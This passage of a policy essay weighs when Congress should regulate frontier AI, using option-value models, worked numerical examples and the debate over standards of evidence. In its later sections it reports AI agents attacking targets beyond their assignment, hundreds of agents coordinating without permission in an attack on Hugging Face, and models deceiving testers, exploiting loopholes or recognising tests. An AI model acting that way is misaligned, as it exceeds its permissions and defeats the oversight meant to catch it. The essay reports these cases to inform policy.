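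More uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting in this model, as long as the average harm stays the same. When Pindyck widened the range, so that each ton might do no harm or twice the expected amount, the advantage of waiting grew from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting saves money when the harm turns out to be low and the government can skip the expense, and a wider range makes the low outcome lower. In his 1998 version, where the harm fluctuates forever, a government should wait until the harm reaches some multiple of the ordinary break-even point. With a 4 percent discount rate, no upward trend and annual fluctuations of 20 percent, his formula gives a multiple of two.

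This result gives some support to the view that AI risk is too uncertain to legislate on. But in Pindyck's model the pollutant builds up gradually and the government can always act in ten years, whereas a sudden catastrophe could remove that second chance. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that economic irreversibility, which includes political inflexibility as well as sunk costs, often has a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. He returned to the question with a model in which the damage has a tipping point, which is closer to extreme AI risk.

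The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn the second irreversibility into a rule for governments. Under the version discussed in *Precautionary principle* (Gollier 2001), a lack of full scientific knowledge is no reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures. This rule is fairly mild, because someone still has to show that the measure is cost-effective. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich 2003) identifies conditions under which the principle is efficient, ties it to the option value that Arrow and Fisher had studied, and explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

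In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich name two effects besides irreversibility that may support the principle. People may protect themselves more when the future is uncertain, and they may dislike risks whose probabilities they do not know. Gollier and Treich also warn that politicians can misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require regulators to ban or control any activity that might cause serious harm. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects them because uncertainty alone does not justify precaution. He still wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead. A strong version also gives no answer when both choices could do permanent damage. If a long American pause let a less careful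 country take the lead in AI, the effects of the pause might be irreversible too.

### A worked example

This illustration combines the two irreversibilities, using invented numbers. A law costs C, including enforcement, compliance and any benefits of AI that it delays. A certain risk is real with probability p, and if it is, the law prevents a loss L. If Congress waits one two-year term, it learns whether the risk is real. But if the risk is real, the loss occurs during those two years with probability q. If the risk is real and the loss has not occurred by then, the later Congress passes the law with probability r.

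Suppose first that Congress must choose now or never. The law costs C for certain, and without it the expected loss is pL. If p is 10 percent, the law is worth passing as long as C is below 10 percent of L.

Now suppose that Congress can wait. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome of waiting | Probability | If r = 1 | If r = 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk was never real | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
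| The risk is real and strikes first | pq | 0.02 | 0.02 | L |
| The risk is real and the later Congress acts | p(1 − q)r | 0.08 | 0.04 | C |
| The risk is real and the later Congress does not act | p(1 − q)(1 − r) | 0 | 0.04 | L |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding them up gives the expected cost of waiting. Acting now is better if

C < p[qL + (1 − q)(rC + (1 − r)L)]

If the later Congress is sure to act on a real risk (r = 1):

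1. C < 0.02L + 0.08C
2. 0.92C < 0.02L
3. C < 0.022L, or 2.2 percent of L

The highest acceptable cost falls from 10 percent of L to 2.2 percent because waiting lets Congress avoid paying for a law against a risk that has a 90 percent chance of not being real.

If the later Congress has only an even chance of acting (r = 0.5):

1. C < 0.02L + 0.04C + 0.04L
2. 0.96C < 0.06L
3. C < 0.0625L, or 6.25 percent of L

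Finally, suppose that r is 1 again, but Congress can repeal the law and recover half of C if the risk proves unreal. This happens 90 percent of the time, so the expected cost of acting now is C − 0.9 × 0.5C = 0.55C:

1. 0.55C < 0.02L + 0.08C
2. 0.47C < 0.02L
3. C < 0.043L, or 4.3 percent of L

If half the cost can be recovered, Congress should therefore be willing to pay nearly twice as much for an early law. Pindyck explains that a government can recover part of a policy's cost if the cost is a stream of payments that stops on repeal. The cost of a yearly audit fits this description better than the cost of abandoning a product. He adds that companies expecting a repeal would put off some of their spending, which makes more of the cost recoverable. Under an AI law, this delay might also postpone some of the protection. Congress would need the same votes to repeal the law as to pass any other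 bill, unless the law had a sunset clause ending it on a set date.

These differences can lead members of Congress to vote differently on the same bill, even if they care equally about safety and innovation. Suppose C is 4 percent of L, and four such members agree on this, on how bad the harm would be, and on a 10 percent chance that the risk is real. The first puts q at 20 percent and is certain that the next Congress will act on good evidence. For her, waiting has an expected cost of 2.3 percent of L, so she votes to wait. The second agrees with her about q but gives the next Congress only an even chance of acting. For him, waiting has an expected cost of 6.2 percent of L, so he votes for the bill. The third trusts the next Congress but thinks a real risk has a 50 percent chance of striking first. The fourth shares the first member's estimates but thinks repeal would recover half the bill's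 cost. Both also vote for the bill.

The highest acceptable C, as a share of L, varies with q and r as follows, still with p = 0.1 and nothing recoverable:

| Chance that a real risk strikes first (q) | Later Congress sure to act (r = 1) | Later Congress has an even chance of acting (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 9.1% |

Someone who trusts Congress should care a great deal about forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive, because moving from the top row to the bottom raises the limit almost fifteenfold. For someone who doubts Congress, the same change less than doubles it. The answer depends on the product (1 − q)r, the probability that a later law comes in time to stop a real risk. This is 40 percent when q is 20 percent and r is 50 percent, and also when q is 60 percent and r is 100 percent. A member who fears fast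 progress and a member who distrusts Congress can therefore reach the same answer for different reasons.

The example leaves out lead time. If the later law needed longer to take effect than the early one, q would be higher.

### Where the information comes from

The example also assumes that Congress will know after two years whether the risk is real. If Congress learned nothing in that time, the limit would go back to 10 percent, because waiting would leave the country exposed without improving the decision. If Congress had an even chance of learning the truth, and the later Congress would pass the law if it was still unsure, the limit would be 4.3 percent, the same as for a law with half its cost recoverable.

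Two years without a disaster would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real, and a 20 percent chance that a real risk would cause a disaster within two years. Two years without a disaster would then lower the probability that the risk is real only to 8.2 percent.

The companies that a law would regulate hold much of the better evidence. *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a theoretical study of when to act, covers the case of a firm that wants its regulator to delay. The firm chooses what information to acquire and disclose, and the prospect of learning more later makes the regulator more willing to wait. Anthropic may not have had any such purpose when it redacted METR's assessment. Congress can get more information by requiring disclosure, so some laws would leave a later Congress better informed.

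The conclusions of economic models of AI depend on how people in the model learn about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply because time passes. In their model, an economy can move its industries, one by one, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that it is safe. Society does best by adopting the technology slowly at first and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

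In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of an eventual disaster at 20 percent and assumed that if one was coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the new technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improved by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improved by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improved by 3.8 percent.

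*Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, surprisingly, that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage in the model grows with the technology's capabilities. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison, while an irreversible disaster loses a great deal. A later version of the abstract limits the finding to cases where the damage is large. Private companies in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too quickly unless the government taxes or restricts them.

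This argument favors delaying the technology, and the government may need a law to make companies hold back. Rinehart would let the technology proceed and delay the law instead. Both arguments use the value of information, but they reach nearly opposite policies because they treat different things as hard to reverse.

The model also gives little support to waiting two years for evidence. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, two years without a disaster lower the probability of one from 20 percent to 18.4 percent, and lowering it to 8.4 percent takes about 20 years. They acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that wider use of the technology does not speed up learning and that society is neutral toward risk.

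Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, people discover harm only by using AI, and using it more in the first period makes discovery more likely. If they can then stop, adopting AI may be worthwhile even when the expected result in the first period is a loss.

For instance, let full adoption bring a benefit of 1 in each period, let the damage be 4 if AI is harmful, and let gains in the second period count for 90 percent of gains today. Someone who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. But with a 70 percent chance AI proves safe and people keep using it, which is worth 0.63. Adoption is therefore worthwhile, and it stays so until the chance of harm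 reaches about 39 percent. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the general condition where his own payoff formula implies a plus; the 39 percent follows from the payoff formula.)

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without releasing AI to the public. He compares first-period adoption with the level that would be best if nobody could learn anything. "Optimistic" means that the expected benefits of AI exceed its expected damage.

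| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; faster if pessimistic, unless the outlook is too poor |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Gans was mainly discussing job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, where society can survive the first signs of harm and respond. With an extreme risk, the first unmistakable sign might be the catastrophe itself. Smaller signs can come first. For example, people learned something about how AI agents can behave from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and they were still able to respond. It is uncertain whether enough such warnings would come before a much larger harm.

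A ban on releasing advanced AI would stop people from learning from its use. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would let that learning continue, and could speed it up by sending information to the government. Gans's model is therefore a stronger argument against the Sanders-Casar bill than against a reporting law.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The company may care less than society about the harm, or gain more than its share of the benefits, and the regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how quickly the technology can grow that the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. If the technology has a finite number of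 possible levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one.

Their result depends on a regulator who can measure the technology's scale, enforce the cap perfectly and revise it in light of the evidence. No federal official has that power over frontier models, so someone would have to create it before the rule could adapt. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cases where researchers can make a dangerous technology safer over time. Slower development then has value beyond learning about the original danger, but delay in Congress does not bring the same gain if companies keep developing at full speed.

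*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* concludes that the less precise a law is, the sooner legislators should enact it, because general wording can fit circumstances they did not foresee. By this reasoning, Congress should require companies to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk sooner than it sets a number such as the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold. But companies and officials may not know what such a general duty requires.

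### Partial laws and losses too large to price

The law in the worked example prevents all of L. If it prevented only a tenth, every limit would fall to a tenth of its value, so 2.2 percent would become 0.22 percent and 6.25 percent would become about 0.63 percent. An advocate who thinks an AI law would do only a little good therefore has to show that it would cost little.

Waiting might produce a better law, as Johnson's case for waiting assumes. Suppose a law passed now would prevent 10 percent of the harm, one passed in two years would prevent 20 percent, and passing the first would rule out the second. Suppose also that the later Congress is sure to act, but there is a 20 percent chance that its law would come too late to stop a real risk. Waiting then prevents 0.8 × 20 = 16 percent of the harm on average, so Congress should wait even if the early law costs nothing. If the later Congress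 has only an even chance of acting, waiting prevents 8 percent, and the early law is better if its costs are low enough. If Congress can amend the early law later, the prospect of a better version is no longer a reason to wait.

The size of L causes a deeper difficulty. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each makes human extinction an $80 quadrillion loss. Even if the risk had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real, with q at 20 percent and a later Congress sure to act, a fully effective law would be worth passing now at any cost below about $16 billion. Nobody can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but the acceptable cost is a thousand times higher for the first. The same arithmetic would justify spending billions to block the law if someone thought it had a similarly tiny chance of causing extinction by helping a reckless competitor.

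Money may also be the wrong measure. Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damage directly from output, which suits lost production better than lost lives. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the right use of a technology with a small chance of causing extinction depends heavily on how much people dislike risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives. If there is such a limit, rich societies have less to gain from faster growth and more reason to protect what they have.

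When L is so large that C hardly matters, the timing decision depends on which option prevents more harm. If an early law would rule out a later one, Congress should act now only if the early law would prevent at least (1 − q)r times as much harm as the later one. With q at 20 percent, the early law would have to prevent at least 80 percent as much if the later Congress were sure to act, and 40 percent as much if that Congress had an even chance of acting. If Congress could strengthen the early law afterwards, almost any law that reduced the danger would be worth passing now, unless passing it made Congress less likely to strengthen it later.

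## How much evidence should come before a law

The worked example used a 10 percent probability that the risk is real. Members of Congress have no such figure, so they must decide how much evidence from incident reports, laboratory tests and conflicting expert opinions is enough to justify a law.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Legislators who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the danger. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that if legislators wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

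The dilemma is worst for extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media. The evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities comes from modeling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. A legislature that always waited for robust evidence would therefore start with deepfakes and leave loss of control until last, however dangerous loss of control was.

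Much depends on who has to supply the proof. Some of the risk management schemes in the 2025 edition require action when new evidence of danger appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the developer can release it under the first kind of scheme but not under the second.

### Three standards of proof

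A legislator could ask for proof that a harm has already happened. She could also settle for a credible account of how it would happen, backed by test results, or act because well-informed people expect it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to asking for demonstrated harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues something its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They think misalignment resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more observation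 would do little to resolve it. Waiting can be valuable when a risk is speculative in this sense, provided someone does the research in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of weighing such a risk, which is to multiply its probability by the harm it would cause. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no similar past events and no precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

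In May 2026 they returned to the question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They do not rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for a restriction if it anticipates a harm nobody has demonstrated, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or comes from the executive by emergency declaration or similar means. They see transparency and auditing as common ground with people who fear AI much more than they do, and complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on either.

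On this view, fairly little evidence is enough to justify the FRONTIER Act's incident reports, but its emergency power needs much more because it would let an official stop a company's work before any harm occurred. Congress would at least have created that power through ordinary legislation.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accept a wider range of evidence. Besides observed harm, they include historical comparisons, modeling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system fail. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. This example favors their argument a little too much, because physicists understand nuclear explosions very well, while they themselves describe methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc".

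They recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a recipe from a library book adds little, but one that helps a novice past the steps where novices usually fail could add a lot. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) praises this test but argues that the draft still exaggerated the harms and that governments should regulate specific applications instead of advanced models. Regulating applications would have helped little at Hugging Face, where the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had built an application.

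People who act on expert forecasts need less evidence still. *Radical Optionality*, a fuller case for the strategy Bullock described, starts from a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is reasonable to hire experts because of that possibility, but it doesn't help much in deciding when Congress should do more. Forecasts differ by decades, and for years some experts have expected disaster soon. If one alarming forecast were enough evidence, it would have justified voting for almost any AI bill in 2023.

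Demonstrated harm can understate future risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's impacts may be gradual only at first. If so, an early record of modest, manageable harm would be falsely reassuring. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, partly because it would be dangerous for the United States to slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

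The worked example can also show how probable a risk must be before a given law is worth passing. Let c be the law's cost as a share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose again that a real risk has a 20 percent chance of striking within two years, and that the later Congress is sure to act if it does not. Congress should then pass the law now if

p > c / (0.2 + 0.8c)

| Cost of the law, as a share of the loss it would prevent | Lowest probability that justifies acting now |
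|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 36% |

A reporting law that imposes little burden therefore needs much weaker evidence than a burdensome restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor could object to this reasoning on the grounds that nobody can tell a 0.5 percent risk from a 0.05 percent one, but they support reporting requirements because the information would be useful whichever view of AI turned out to be right.

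### Does a high standard serve delay?

Demanding evidence before passing a law can stop the evidence from appearing. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that what researchers know about AI is skewed by what companies disclose and what is easy to measure. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but didn't publish a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers' advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may be creating evidence against the company.

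A good safety record can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings.

Casper and colleagues accuse some advocates of "evidence-based" policy of repeating an old tactic. They print three unattributed quotations, one about tobacco, one about climate change and one about AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also criticize a 2024 article that called for science-based AI policy, because it did not disclose business affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors.

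The quotations are weak evidence of motive, because someone protecting profits and someone who honestly finds the evidence thin will ask for more research in much the same words. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but Casper and colleagues do not produce a comparable document about extreme AI risk. The 2024 article, of which Bommasani was the first author, also recommended a high standard of proof only for "highly committal" policies.

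In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to move faster on process rules, such as a duty to register a model or report an incident. They list 15 measures that would produce more information, including risk assessments, whistleblower protections and records of computing use. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

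Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. The libertarian worry that agencies will look for reasons to use their powers applies here too.

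A process requirement can also become a substantive one. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits are mostly process, but if the government penalized companies for failing the outside assessors' test weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, it would in effect be deciding which models they could release.

By 2026 people from all these camps were working together. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor belonged to the writing group for Bengio's report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. That report makes no specific policy recommendations. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an August summary of points on which AI researchers agree, concludes that policymakers could greatly help research by setting up ways for frontier developers to report what they know.

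### California's veto and its later law

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have made developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required developers to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill in an open letter, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

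In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any state approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, so he was not asking for demonstrated harm. He wanted an analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, which is closer to the standard in the California Report he later commissioned.

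Most of his specific complaints were about the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and it applied strict standards even to basic functions. New evidence of danger would not have resolved the last two complaints.

On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues had by then described what changed in the first nine months after the veto:

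- Models had become much better at reasoning through problems in several steps, and AI agents could carry out simple errands online with little supervision.
- OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and the company reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
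- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.
- Researchers found more cases of models deceiving people strategically or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and models could often tell when someone was testing them.

None of this was a mass-casualty event, so someone who agreed with Lofgren's letter in 2024 could still have agreed with it in 2025. The case for a law had become considerably stronger for anyone who accepted test results as evidence, although much of the new evidence came from the companies themselves.

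The bill had also changed, and no longer required a way to shut models down. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes requirements for transparency, reporting of potential critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from companies that do not comply, and a state department must recommend updates to the law every year. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom emphasized that the law would help the state monitor, evaluate and respond to incidents.

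SB 1047 and SB 53 share some common ground. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that SB 1047 mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Like SB 1047, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, even though Newsom had criticized that approach.

The effects of the new evidence and of the changes to the bill are hard to separate, since nobody offered Newsom SB 53 in 2024 or SB 1047 in 2025. The changes to the bill probably mattered more, because if new evidence of danger had been decisive, he would probably have signed a bill at least as strict as the one he had rejected, and he signed a lighter one. The new evidence may still have made it harder for him to reject a second bill outright.

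### The evidence of 2026

Bullock dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose cyber capabilities he calls unprecedented. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, report that criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

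Even if language models are very good at finding vulnerabilities, defenders may gain as much as attackers or more. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have been better than people at detecting software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them well because they know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask how much danger language models add beyond these tools. They concede that earlier advances gave attackers a temporary advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defenses will be at real risk.

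The UK AI Security Institute tested what a model might do without being asked. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), it gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cyber task in a simulation. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model also completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, were off during the tests. The results are good evidence that the newer model was more inclined or better able to exceed its instructions, but they do not show how often the public version, with its safeguards on, would attack a real system.

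METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

That finding weakens some interpretations of the incident. The agents were already in a test of hacking ability, and METR did not find that they were trying to seize power. But the incident also weakens an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to prove themselves in less critical settings before anyone trusts them with important decisions, and bad behavior there to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. In this incident, the failure in the test harmed an outside company, Hugging Face,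 and OpenAI did not notice for roughly a week.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that other cases may have gone unreported. It cites two incidents that came to light later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and another involving a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It also notes that European regulators may share companies' reports with their American counterparts, so Congress could learn from incidents reported under the EU law.

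The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming than the virology scores suggest. A randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work found no statistically significant improvement on its main outcome. Even if AI can answer a virologist's questions, a novice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to grow a virus. The trial does not prove that AI gives no help, because it may have missed a modest effect, did not test trained biologists, and used models from mid-2025.

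By the end of 2026, a legislator who wanted demonstrated harm had a real AI intrusion to cite, but no death toll or damage on a national scale. The intrusion was enough to support incident reporting and better security, but it was far from proof of extreme risk. A legislator who accepted a credible mechanism and tests had a strong case about cyberattacks, a mixed one about biological weapons, and the weakest one about a lasting loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss. The intrusion showed that many agents could coordinate without permission, but OpenAI was able to contain them. Forecasts had also become more alarming, though a legislator willing to act on forecasts alone had enough of them well before 2026.

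### Evidence that may not last

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence will improve, and it might get worse. Today's models often misbehave in ways people can see, as Bing Chat did in its replies and the OpenAI agents did in their messages. Later models may be better at hiding such behavior, or may do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues considered such effects benign so far, but warned that tests might come to underestimate the harm.

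Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent. If dangerous models have learned to recognize the test and it catches only 20 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 26 percent. Congress might then take several years of passes as a sign that the danger had receded, when the test had become worse at detecting it.

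Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They regard deception as an important engineering problem and expect advances in AI to improve its detection too. Researchers can also examine a model's internals instead of relying only on what it says, although the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes methods for explaining a model's output this way as severely limited. If these methods improve quickly enough, later models could be easier to understand than today's, and waiting would not make evidence harder to get.

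Records can disappear even if models stay readable. A law passed in 2028 could require companies to keep records from then on, but it could not recover a log deleted in 2026. This is a good reason to require record-keeping and disclosure early, but little reason for an early ban, which would leave fewer new models to study.

The FRONTIER Act's incident reports would miss some of this evidence because they exclude deception in tests designed to provoke it. Such tests may give the clearest view of deception while models still show it openly.

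## What can go wrong when rules come too early

A legislator can have enough evidence to act and still write a bad law. An early rule may cover the wrong systems, burden small companies more than large ones, remain in force after it has stopped making sense, or help China catch up.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can change a young technology's course fairly easily, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it.

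People who want to wait can cite the first half of the dilemma and people who want to act now can cite the second, but neither half settles the timing. Congress will know more if it waits, but it will face more resistance from an industry that has grown richer and gained customers. If it acts early, it will meet less resistance but may choose the wrong rules. A law can also become entrenched, because the auditors whose jobs depend on it and the companies that have already paid to comply may defend it.

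Collingridge's own answer was that societies should prefer decisions whose mistakes people can recognize and correct cheaply, and should keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling explain that many small units allow more flexibility than a few very large ones that need specialized, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centers, looks more like the second kind.

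Some technologies can be controlled well, contrary to the strongest form of the dilemma, which implies that none can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, gives the examples of civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organizations run the dangerous facilities and engineers can build in several layers of protection. It finds risks harder to manage when their causes are newly identified, when they depend heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is diffuse and weakly defined.

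Frontier AI has all three difficulties. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so the government has few organizations to supervise. That advantage will shrink if training becomes cheap, which is a reason to act before then. The article also warns that letting rules lag behind a technology and then catch up works only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage happens in the meantime. Extreme AI risk may not meet that condition.

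### Thierer's case for a learning period

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the fullest case against early rules. In April 2025, Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, urged a House working group to consider a learning period, a fixed term during which governments may not impose certain new AI regulations. His argument runs roughly as follows:

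1. AI has many forms and changes quickly, so legislators don't yet know which problems need special rules.
2. Rules written too soon could devastate small companies and open-source developers.
3. Consumer protection, civil rights, product recall and liability laws would still apply to AI during the pause.
4. Companies could experiment in the meantime, while officials tested their predictions before turning them into law.
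5. Congress has done this before, for internet taxes in 1998 and commercial spaceflight in 2004.

He worried most about the states. Their legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models.

Thierer was therefore asking Congress to act promptly to stop other legislatures from acting. He also left room for federal safety rules. In September 2025, he told a House subcommittee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its parent agency should oversee frontier safety, and that Congress could give them more authority and money (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He said Congress could also consider "light-touch" rules, such as transparency requirements. His position is compatible with some parts of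 the FRONTIER Act, though probably not with its licensing system or its power to stop a model.

The third step is the weakest for extreme risk. A court can order compensation after an employer's software discriminates, but it could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions. And a company facing damages far larger than its assets has no more to lose if the damage doubles. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, which also favors relying on existing law, concedes that problems on the scale of existential risk are a matter for Congress.

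The fourth step has a gap too, because a pause on mandates would also prevent new reporting duties. Officials would have to learn from whatever companies chose to tell them.

### Rules aimed at the wrong target

AI is a collection of different methods. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legislators who regulate it as one product will write rules so broad that they stifle useful applications or so narrow that they miss new ones. A definition based on computing power can be too broad and too narrow at the same time.

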